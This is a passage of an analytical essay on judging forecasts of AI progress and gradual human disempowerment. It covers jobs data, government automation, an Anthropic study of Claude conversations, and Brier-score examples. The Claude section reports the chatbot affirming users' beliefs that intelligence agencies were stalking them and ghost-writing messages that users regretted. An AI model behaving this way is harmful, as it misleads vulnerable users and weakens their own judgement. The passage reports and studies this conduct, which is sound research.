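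These results don't rule out AI as a cause. Remote work and exposure to AI overlap so much that the analysis depends on the few occupations where they differ. It also tends to attribute the effect to whichever cause is measured more accurately, and remote work is easier to measure. The two may also be connected, since companies that reorganised junior work into separate online tasks during the pandemic made it easier to hand those tasks to AI.

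Recent data fit the AI explanation somewhat better. The share of Americans' work done from home has changed little since 2023, so if the shift to remote work were the only cause of the gap, the gap should have started to level off. Instead, the gap was still widening in June 2026, after the end of Lambert and Schindler's data. But the effects of remote work could also be delayed if companies took years to notice that junior staff learn less at home.

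Even if AI caused the whole gap, that wouldn't show that people were losing influence. New technology has often hurt one group of workers without weakening workers in general. The scenario predicts that the gap will spread to experienced workers, but so far it hasn't.

### Who makes the decisions

The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. In September 2023, 3.7% said they had used it to produce goods or services, and about 9% said so two years later. In late 2025 the bureau began asking about use in any business function, and the figure rose to about 18%. Much of that increase came from the new wording.

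These figures show how many businesses use AI, but not what they let it do. A bakery that uses a chatbot to write its menu counts the same as a bank that lets AI decide who gets a loan. More businesses would use AI under either account, so the survey isn't evidence for one over the other.

Boudreaux's measures would be more useful, but Moon and Boudreaux say no widely accepted metrics exist for tracking the loss of human decision-making. How often people override AI would also be hard to interpret. Suppose an AI advises an official on 100 cases and makes ten mistakes, and the official corrects eight of them. A year later, the official overrides only two recommendations. If the AI now makes only two mistakes, the official is catching both, but if it still makes ten, the official is missing eight.

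An organisation could find out which is happening by deliberately inserting mistakes and counting how many its staff catch. Airports already test baggage screeners this way, by adding images of weapons to X-ray pictures.

### Government and culture

The evidence about government is mostly individual cases. In 2025 Albania appointed an AI system called Diella as a "minister" responsible for public procurement. The title is weak evidence that the system makes the decisions, because the prime minister remained responsible for the government and could remove it. Sharma, McCain and colleagues, whose study of AI conversations is discussed below, note that some British members of parliament seem to use AI to write speeches. This may affect what they say or only save them time.

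An older Australian case shows what losing control to automation could look like, and how people might reverse it. From 2015 the government used an automated system, later known as Robodebt, to reclaim welfare payments. It spread people's annual income evenly over the year, which made many who had worked for only a few months appear to owe money. Staff no longer checked every case, and the government wrongly demanded repayment from more than 400,000 people. After legal challenges the government abandoned the method and agreed to repay the money, and a royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023. Although Robodebt used simple arithmetic rather than AI, it supports the claim that automation can remove human judgement from government. Its reversal counts against the claim that the loss must be permanent.

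Legal complexity, the political measure that Kulveit and colleagues suggest, is unlikely to help much in detecting gradual disempowerment. Laws and regulations were getting longer for decades before AI could draft them, so a further increase could be a continuation of that trend.

Estimates of AI's influence on culture depend on whether researchers count what AI produces or what people choose. The music service Deezer reported in November 2025 that about a third of the tracks it received each day were entirely AI-made, but that these tracks accounted for about 0.5% of listening. Kulveit and colleagues want to measure widely consumed content, and by that measure AI had barely begun to replace musicians on Deezer. This is evidence for the benign account, at least for music at that date. It doesn't cover AI systems that recommend human-made songs, though these systems could shape taste without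 making any music.

### A week of conversations with Claude

Anthropic has the most detailed data on how AI affects individuals. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with its chatbot Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote the gradual disempowerment paper.

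Sharma and colleagues looked for three kinds of harm, in which AI might lead people to believe something false, adopt moral judgements that aren't their own, or act against their values. They used one AI model to discard conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model to rate the potential for each kind of harm as none, mild, moderate or severe. They measured potential because a conversation rarely reveals what someone truly values or what they do afterwards.

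| Finding | Rate |
|---|---|
| Severe potential for false beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that someone had adopted a false belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that someone had acted against their values | 0.018% |
| Severe vulnerability, such as an acute personal crisis | About 0.3% |
| Moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
| The same, in conversations about software development | Under 1% |

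In some of the worst conversations, Claude affirmed people's beliefs that intelligence agencies were stalking them. In others, it wrote romantic messages word for word, and some users sent them and regretted it, with "it wasn't me" a typical complaint. Such conversations are rare, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to leave users with false beliefs.

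The ratings are approximate. More than 95% were within one level of a human's rating, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a model that always answered "mild" would pass it for every conversation except the severe ones. The initial filter also missed about a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe ratings, which makes the published rates slightly too low.

Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Moderate and severe disempowerment potential became more common, especially from about June 2025. A shift towards personal topics doesn't fully explain the increase, because the rate also rose within the riskiest topics.

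But the people giving ratings may have changed. Suppose 1,000 users each rate a conversation, of whom 500 are complaining about basic errors and 20 (2%) had a conversation with disempowerment potential. If a better model halves the complaints, the same 20 conversations make up 2.7% of the remaining 750. Users may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems with AI.

User ratings give some support to the scenario's claim that competition rewards harmful AI. Users gave a thumbs up to conversations with disempowerment potential more often than average. Their ratings were well below average when they showed signs of having acted against their values, but still above average when they had adopted false beliefs, apparently because they hadn't noticed. A company that trained its models directly on these ratings could therefore make the models worse for users. Sharma and colleagues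 also tested a model of the kind Anthropic uses to score answers during training, and it neither favoured nor discouraged disempowering answers much. The commercial pressure is therefore plausible, but the study doesn't show that it has changed Claude.

The study can't show whether people were better off before they used AI. Someone who asks Claude whether to leave a partner might otherwise have asked a friend or an astrologer, who could also have given bad advice. The study also doesn't measure people's influence over society. They could have accurate beliefs and act on their own values in a country where their votes no longer mattered. The study's definition of disempowerment also excludes lost skills unless people need them to understand the world or act on their values. Forgetting how to navigate by the stars doesn't count, because people can use GPS instead. That exclusion is reasonable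 for individuals, but Kulveit and colleagues worry about lost skills because people may need them to take back control.

Sharma and colleagues suggest one way individual effects could spread to institutions. If people who let AI make their judgements do more work than those who don't, employers may favour them, and more of society's work will then reflect AI's judgements. Testing this would require data on which employees rely on AI and what happens to their careers.

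### Laine's history of the future

*A History of the Future, 2025-2040*, by Rudolf Laine, who co-wrote *The Intelligence Curse*, presents a gradual disempowerment scenario with dates. Laine published it in February 2025, a month after DeepSeek released its R1 model, so that release does not count as a correct prediction. The table shows grades for some of his claims about 2025 and 2026.

| Laine's claim | What happened |
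|---|---|
| AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Right: OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached the gold standard in July 2025 |
| Google's Gemini 3 comes out in 2025 and disappoints | Half right: it came out in November but led many benchmarks |
| The US stops Nvidia selling its H20 chip to China in 2025 | Half right: the government blocked sales in April and reversed the decision in July |
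| Google DeepMind's AI solves a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2026 | OpenAI has claimed a solution, which mathematicians have yet to accept |
| AI makes Anthropic's staff 60% more productive by mid-2026 | Probably too low: staff reported a fourfold gain in April, and an outside estimate in August was twofold |
| Free models stay within a year of the best ones | Right so far: Chinese models were about three to six months behind in mid-2026 |
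| Many people call OpenAI's late-2026 model AGI | Close: OpenAI spoke of an "AGI era" when it released GPT-6 Astra in September |
| Big technology companies employ more people | Doubtful: Microsoft and Amazon each cut more than 10,000 jobs in 2025 |
| Companies almost stop hiring new software engineers in 2026 | Too strong, on the available evidence |

The last grade relies on an inference. If companies had stopped hiring young people, roughly a quarter of the workers aged 22 to 25 would turn 26 and leave the group each year, without being replaced. A gap of only 19% after three and a half years suggests that hiring slowed rather than stopped. But the Stanford figure covers all exposed occupations, and software might have done worse than most.

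Laine's forecasts about mathematics and open models did well, but they are weak evidence about disempowerment, because someone who expected people to stay firmly in charge could have made the same ones. He also expected few job losses by the end of 2026, because organisations react slowly, so the lack of widespread displacement fits his scenario and the benign one equally well.

His claims about influence are much harder to grade. He describes a minority of people who give up almost all human contact for AI companions, but doesn't say how large that minority is. In his story, white-collar workers keep their jobs but spend more time supervising AI, which wouldn't show up in employment figures. Some politicians also realise "in private" by 2027 that a smaller population would no longer harm the national interest, but outsiders couldn't check whether they had.

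### One claim as a forecasting question

Drago and Laine's claim that AI will make junior staff unnecessary is easier to test. A forecaster could ask:

*In December 2028, will employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations be at least 35% below where it would be if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations since November 2022?*

The source could be the Canaries Dashboard, which Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) describes as a monthly update based on ADP's payroll data. The resolution criteria should specify the occupations and the formula from the August 2026 paper, and use the first data published for that month. They should also require US unemployment to stay below 7% throughout 2028, because a deep recession could widen the gap even if AI had no effect on it. If unemployment reaches 7%, or the lab stops publishing the data, the forecasts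 are not scored.

If the gap grew steadily from zero in November 2022 to 19% in June 2026, the same pace would bring it to about 32% by December 2028, slightly below the threshold. For the answer to be yes, the gap would have to grow modestly faster.

The gap could pass 35%, resolving the question yes, while people kept control and still had the influence to decide how to live with AI. Young people might study for longer and start work at 26, or choose nursing and construction over office work. Voters might tax AI companies to pay for training, and the companies might comply because the government could still enforce its laws.

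The question could also resolve no even if people lost control. A government might require companies to keep hiring graduates, who would approve AI's decisions without reading them. Or robots might replace builders and nurses as fast as chatbots replaced office workers. If employment in exposed and less exposed occupations fell by the same 90%, the gap between them would be zero.

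## What near-term scores can say about AGI and disempowerment

A forecaster who did well on questions about 2025 and 2026 deserves some trust about 2027, but their record is evidence about AGI only to the extent that the same skill applies to both. Suppose an observer trusted Maya and Tom equally, and now favours Maya by ten to one because her recent forecasts were much better. If her skill is certain to carry over to AGI, the observer should favour her AGI forecast with 91% confidence. If there is only a 30% chance that it carries over, that confidence should be 0.3 × 0.91 + 0.7 × 0.5, or 62%.

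Nobody has measured that 30%. Sarma and colleagues warn that people can be well calibrated on precise, short-term questions but badly calibrated on vague, long-term ones. They also see no empirical basis for choosing between AI researchers, who know the technology, and superforecasters, who know how to forecast. The two groups were about equally accurate on the early questions of the 2022 tournament, so the results couldn't show which group is more likely to be right about the long run.

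Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, give a reason to expect that skill at forecasting benchmark scores will transfer poorly to forecasting AGI. Experts tend to do well at repetitive tasks with quick feedback. People who forecast benchmarks learn within months how wrong they were, but people who forecast AGI learn almost nothing until it arrives. The paper also distinguishes progress that needs only money and hard work from progress that needs new ideas. Project managers can estimate roughly when a video game will be finished, but mathematicians rarely try to predict when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis. Skill at forecasting benchmark scores should therefore carry over fairly well if AGI needs only more of the work that already raises those scores, but it may be of little use if AGI needs a new idea.

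### The audit of 95 predictions

Armstrong and Sotala audited 95 AI timeline predictions, the earliest from the 1950s. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single date. About a third of the 62 "expert" predictions were for AI to arrive in 16 to 25 years, as were 13 of the 33 "non-expert" ones. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise had not improved the predictions.

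Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that Armstrong and Sotala had compared experts with non-experts incorrectly because they misread a column in their spreadsheet. The column recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, but they took it to record whether an expert had made the prediction. As a result, Ray Kurzweil and at least four other people appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016) accepted the correction in a post with the same title, and Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who had made them.

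| Group | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups do differ, although the data are sparse and can't show which group was more accurate.

The comparison with failed predictions has a different flaw, which AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains. Suppose that in 1980, 1990, 2000 and 2010, ten people predict AI within 10 years, ten within 20 and ten within 30. By 2011, if AI hasn't arrived, 60 of the 120 predictions have failed. Half of the failures are ten-year predictions, although these make up a third of the total. Failed predictions therefore tend to have shorter time horizons than the rest, even if the way people make predictions hasn't changed. If the two groups look alike, as they did in the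 audit, recent predictions probably differ from older ones.

Some of the audit's pessimism is still justified. AI Impacts directly compared predictions from before and after 2000 and found that their distributions were very similar. If people keep predicting that AI is about the same number of years away as the decades pass, they may not be learning much from events.

Sarma and colleagues quote the original finding in their discussion of calibration and mention neither criticism. GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 drafted most of their text. The human team corrected invented references and wrong dates, then checked every citation. Such a check confirms that a paper contains the claim, but it can easily miss a correction published elsewhere. Researchers who write without AI miss such corrections too. A separate concern is that the models come from three of the companies whose progress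 the review assesses. Sarma and colleagues noticed no systematic bias in the drafts, but also recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict.

Under most forecasters' definitions, AGI has not arrived, so no forecast of its date has yet proved right. Every forecast that has failed so far was too early, because a forecast of 2060 can't fail before then unless AGI arrives first. Public statements also seem to give earlier dates than surveys do, by less than a decade according to AI Impacts (2015). Studying only failed AGI dates would therefore suggest that forecasters expect AI too soon, and studying only benchmark questions that resolved ahead of schedule would suggest the opposite.

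### Ten questions and one growth rate

Near-term records can also contain less evidence than their number of questions suggests. Suppose there are ten questions about whether AI will reach certain benchmark scores next year. It will reach all ten if effective compute grows tenfold and none if it grows threefold. Maya thinks tenfold growth is 90% likely and Tom thinks it is 10% likely, so each gives that probability to all ten questions.

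Growth turns out to be tenfold. Maya's average Brier score is 0.01 and Tom's is 0.81. If the ten questions were independent, the evidence would favour Maya by 9^10 (about 3.5 billion) to one. But all ten depended on the same growth rate, to which she gave nine times the probability he did, so the evidence favours her by only nine to one, the same as for a single question.

Real questions are rarely so closely linked. If every pair of *n* scores has a correlation of *r*, their average is about as informative as the average of

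*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent scores. Ten scores with a correlation of 0.5 are worth fewer than two independent ones, and with a correlation of 0.1 they are worth about five.

A good record on varied questions is therefore stronger evidence than an equally good record on ten benchmarks. Varied questions can also show why someone did well. In the 2022 tournament, for example, the experts' optimism about technology made their forecasts better on AI but worse on climate.

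### "AGI 2027"

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review from the venture capital firm Air Street Capital, has an unusually long public record of forecasts. Since 2018, its team has made several each year and graded them the following year. Of the 69 graded so far, the team counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. That is a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for those that were partly right.

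These figures are hard to interpret because the forecasts have no probabilities. A person who predicted only near-certain events could score close to 100%. The team argues that most of its forecasts concern unlikely events, which would make 48% impressive, but nobody recorded how unlikely those events seemed at the time.

The grading can be generous even when a forecast contains numbers. In 2021 the team predicted that a model would match the best score on ImageNet, an image recognition test, with a tenth of the parameters. It graded this as correct because a Google model scored 89.53%, against the earlier best of 90.88%, with about a fifth of the parameters. Outsiders can spot this because the team publishes its original wording and its reasons for each grade.

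The team says its misses have more to do with timing than direction. In 2018, for example, it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the US–China trade war within a year. Chips became central to American export controls, but not until 2022. A prediction that comes true three years late may still be good enough for an investor, but an AGI timeline predicts little besides timing.

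One of the nine forecasts in the State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) is just the words "AGI 2027." The team requires a forecast to have a named event, a threshold and a deadline, but this one has only a deadline. Gary Marcus predicts in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026* that there will be no AGI in 2026 or 2027. He counts 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct. Both sides graded their own records, and without an agreed test for AGI, both could claim success at the end of 2027.

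### Forecasts that change events

A forecast can help make itself true. Gordon Moore observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling at a steady rate. Chip companies then planned around that rate because they expected to fall behind if they didn't. Sarma and colleagues quote Moore's later description of the trend as "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". A forecast of AGI by 2028 might likewise attract the money and researchers that make that date achievable. The forecaster's good score would then partly reflect how persuasive they were.

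A warning can worsen a forecaster's score by helping to prevent the event it forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that AI will cause a disaster next year. The government responds with new rules, and the disaster doesn't happen. The forecaster's Brier score is 0.16, while someone who said 0% gets 0, the best possible score. This problem is especially serious for gradual disempowerment, because people who forecast it usually hope that someone will prevent it.

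Forecasters can reduce the problem by giving separate probabilities for the case in which governments respond and the case in which they don't. This doesn't help if forecasters all make the same mistake. Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, so their forecasts may agree without being independent.

### When the condition fails

Many 2026 timelines assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. In August, OpenAI said it had paused some of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic said it had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models. The AI Futures Project's August forecasts assumed that companies would go as fast as technically feasible, and these pauses arguably broke that condition. Its November forecasts assume only that there is no *substantial*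 slowdown. This allows short pauses, but someone has to decide what counts as substantial.

If the condition clearly fails, graders should leave the forecast unscored. The forecaster should not lose points for the date or claim that it would have been right. But they should still be scored on how likely they thought a slowdown was. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance of a slowdown before the end of 2030, and a 50% chance of AGI by then if there is no slowdown and 10% if there is one. A slowdown happens, and AGI does not arrive.

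| Forecast for the end of 2030 | Probability | Result | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A slowdown happens | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| AGI arrives, if there is no slowdown | 50% | Not scored | – |
| AGI arrives, if there is a slowdown | 10% | No | 0.01 |
| AGI arrives, with or without a slowdown | 38% | No | 0.14 |

The last probability follows from the other three (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1). A forecaster who publishes only the 50% can blame any missed date on a slowdown, so graders should ask for all four numbers in advance. For a short pause, the rules could extend the deadline by the length of the pause. Milestones that resolved before the slowdown should keep their scores.

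Leaving forecasts unscored is also a problem because fast progress can itself cause a slowdown. The 2026 pauses followed security incidents involving the companies' own AI agents. In a hypothetical set of 100 futures, companies would reach AGI by 2030 in 50 if nobody intervened. Frightening incidents lead to a slowdown in 30 of those 50, while only five of the other 50 have a slowdown. AGI then arrives in 20 of the 65 futures without a slowdown, or 31%.

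A forecaster who said 50% would be right about what would happen if nobody intervened, but overconfident about the futures in which nobody actually does. Graders can only observe the second case, so forecasters need to say which one they mean.

### What a near-term miss can refute

Near-term results are still useful. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who tracked benchmark forecasts from 2021 to 2023. AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress, and the result on the MATH benchmark was far above what they had thought likely. By the second year, machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but superforecasters' forecasts were still too low. An error in one year could be bad luck, especially if all the questions depend on a single growth rate, but repeating it after seeing the results suggests a faulty assumption that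 would probably affect longer forecasts too.

Near-term results are most informative about an AGI forecast when they measure one of its inputs. Cotra's model used a rate of algorithmic progress that proved much too low, and correcting it brings the model's date forward. This correction doesn't depend on whether skill at near-term forecasting carries over to forecasting AGI.

A correct near-term forecast proves less than a failed one. Aschenbrenner was about right on the growth of computing power, but that didn't test his claim about how much of it AGI needs. A miss can also be hard to explain. The AI Futures Project could not say why its August model had given such a low chance to the research speed-up it inferred in November. Armstrong and Sotala treat a good record on interim predictions as some evidence that a forecaster knows the subject, which seems about right.

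A forecaster's record on AI benchmarks is weaker evidence about gradual disempowerment, which depends on what companies, governments and voters do with AI. On its forecasts from 2018 to 2024, the State of AI Report's team scored 75% on industry, 63% on research, and 38% each on geopolitics and investment, counting partial hits as half. The last two categories had four forecasts each, and the team did better on policy, so the difference may be due to chance. Still, there is little reason to assume that someone who can predict a mathematics score can also predict whether a ministry will keep its human officials. Hardly any result from the next few years could refute Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, because they give no rates.

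### Questions that would tell more

Better questions would remove some of these obstacles. A conditional question could, for example, define a slowdown as a total of 90 days in which the three largest AI companies train no new frontier models. Forecasters would then give one answer assuming a slowdown and another assuming none, and the definition would prevent later disputes about whether a two-week pause counted.

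Graders should also publish their method, including how they will average the scores, before the results come in. The AI Futures Project's grade for AI 2027 depended heavily on which average it chose. Registering the method in advance would have removed that choice, but grading a qualitative claim would still have required judgement. To reduce bias in that judgement, two outside graders could work separately without knowing whose forecast they were grading. Armstrong and Sotala suggest a similar exercise for judging predictions by non-experts, asking whether the prediction would seem as convincing if it came from Warren Buffett or the Unabomber.

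Publishing data also helps. Sotala says his error was discovered because he and Armstrong had made their spreadsheet public. Sarma and colleagues want researchers to challenge the main timeline models, replicate them, and build competing ones.

Forecasters could also test directly whether short-range accuracy carries over to long-range accuracy. In forecasting tournaments, giving more weight to people with good records has made short-range forecasts more accurate, but Sarma and colleagues call extending this to long-range questions an open problem. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has collected forecasts from the same people for 2026 and 2030. In 2031 the institute could check whether those who did best on the 2026 questions also did best on the 2030 ones. That would give the first real estimate of the 30% in Maya's case, though only for a gap of four years and for questions with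 clear answers.
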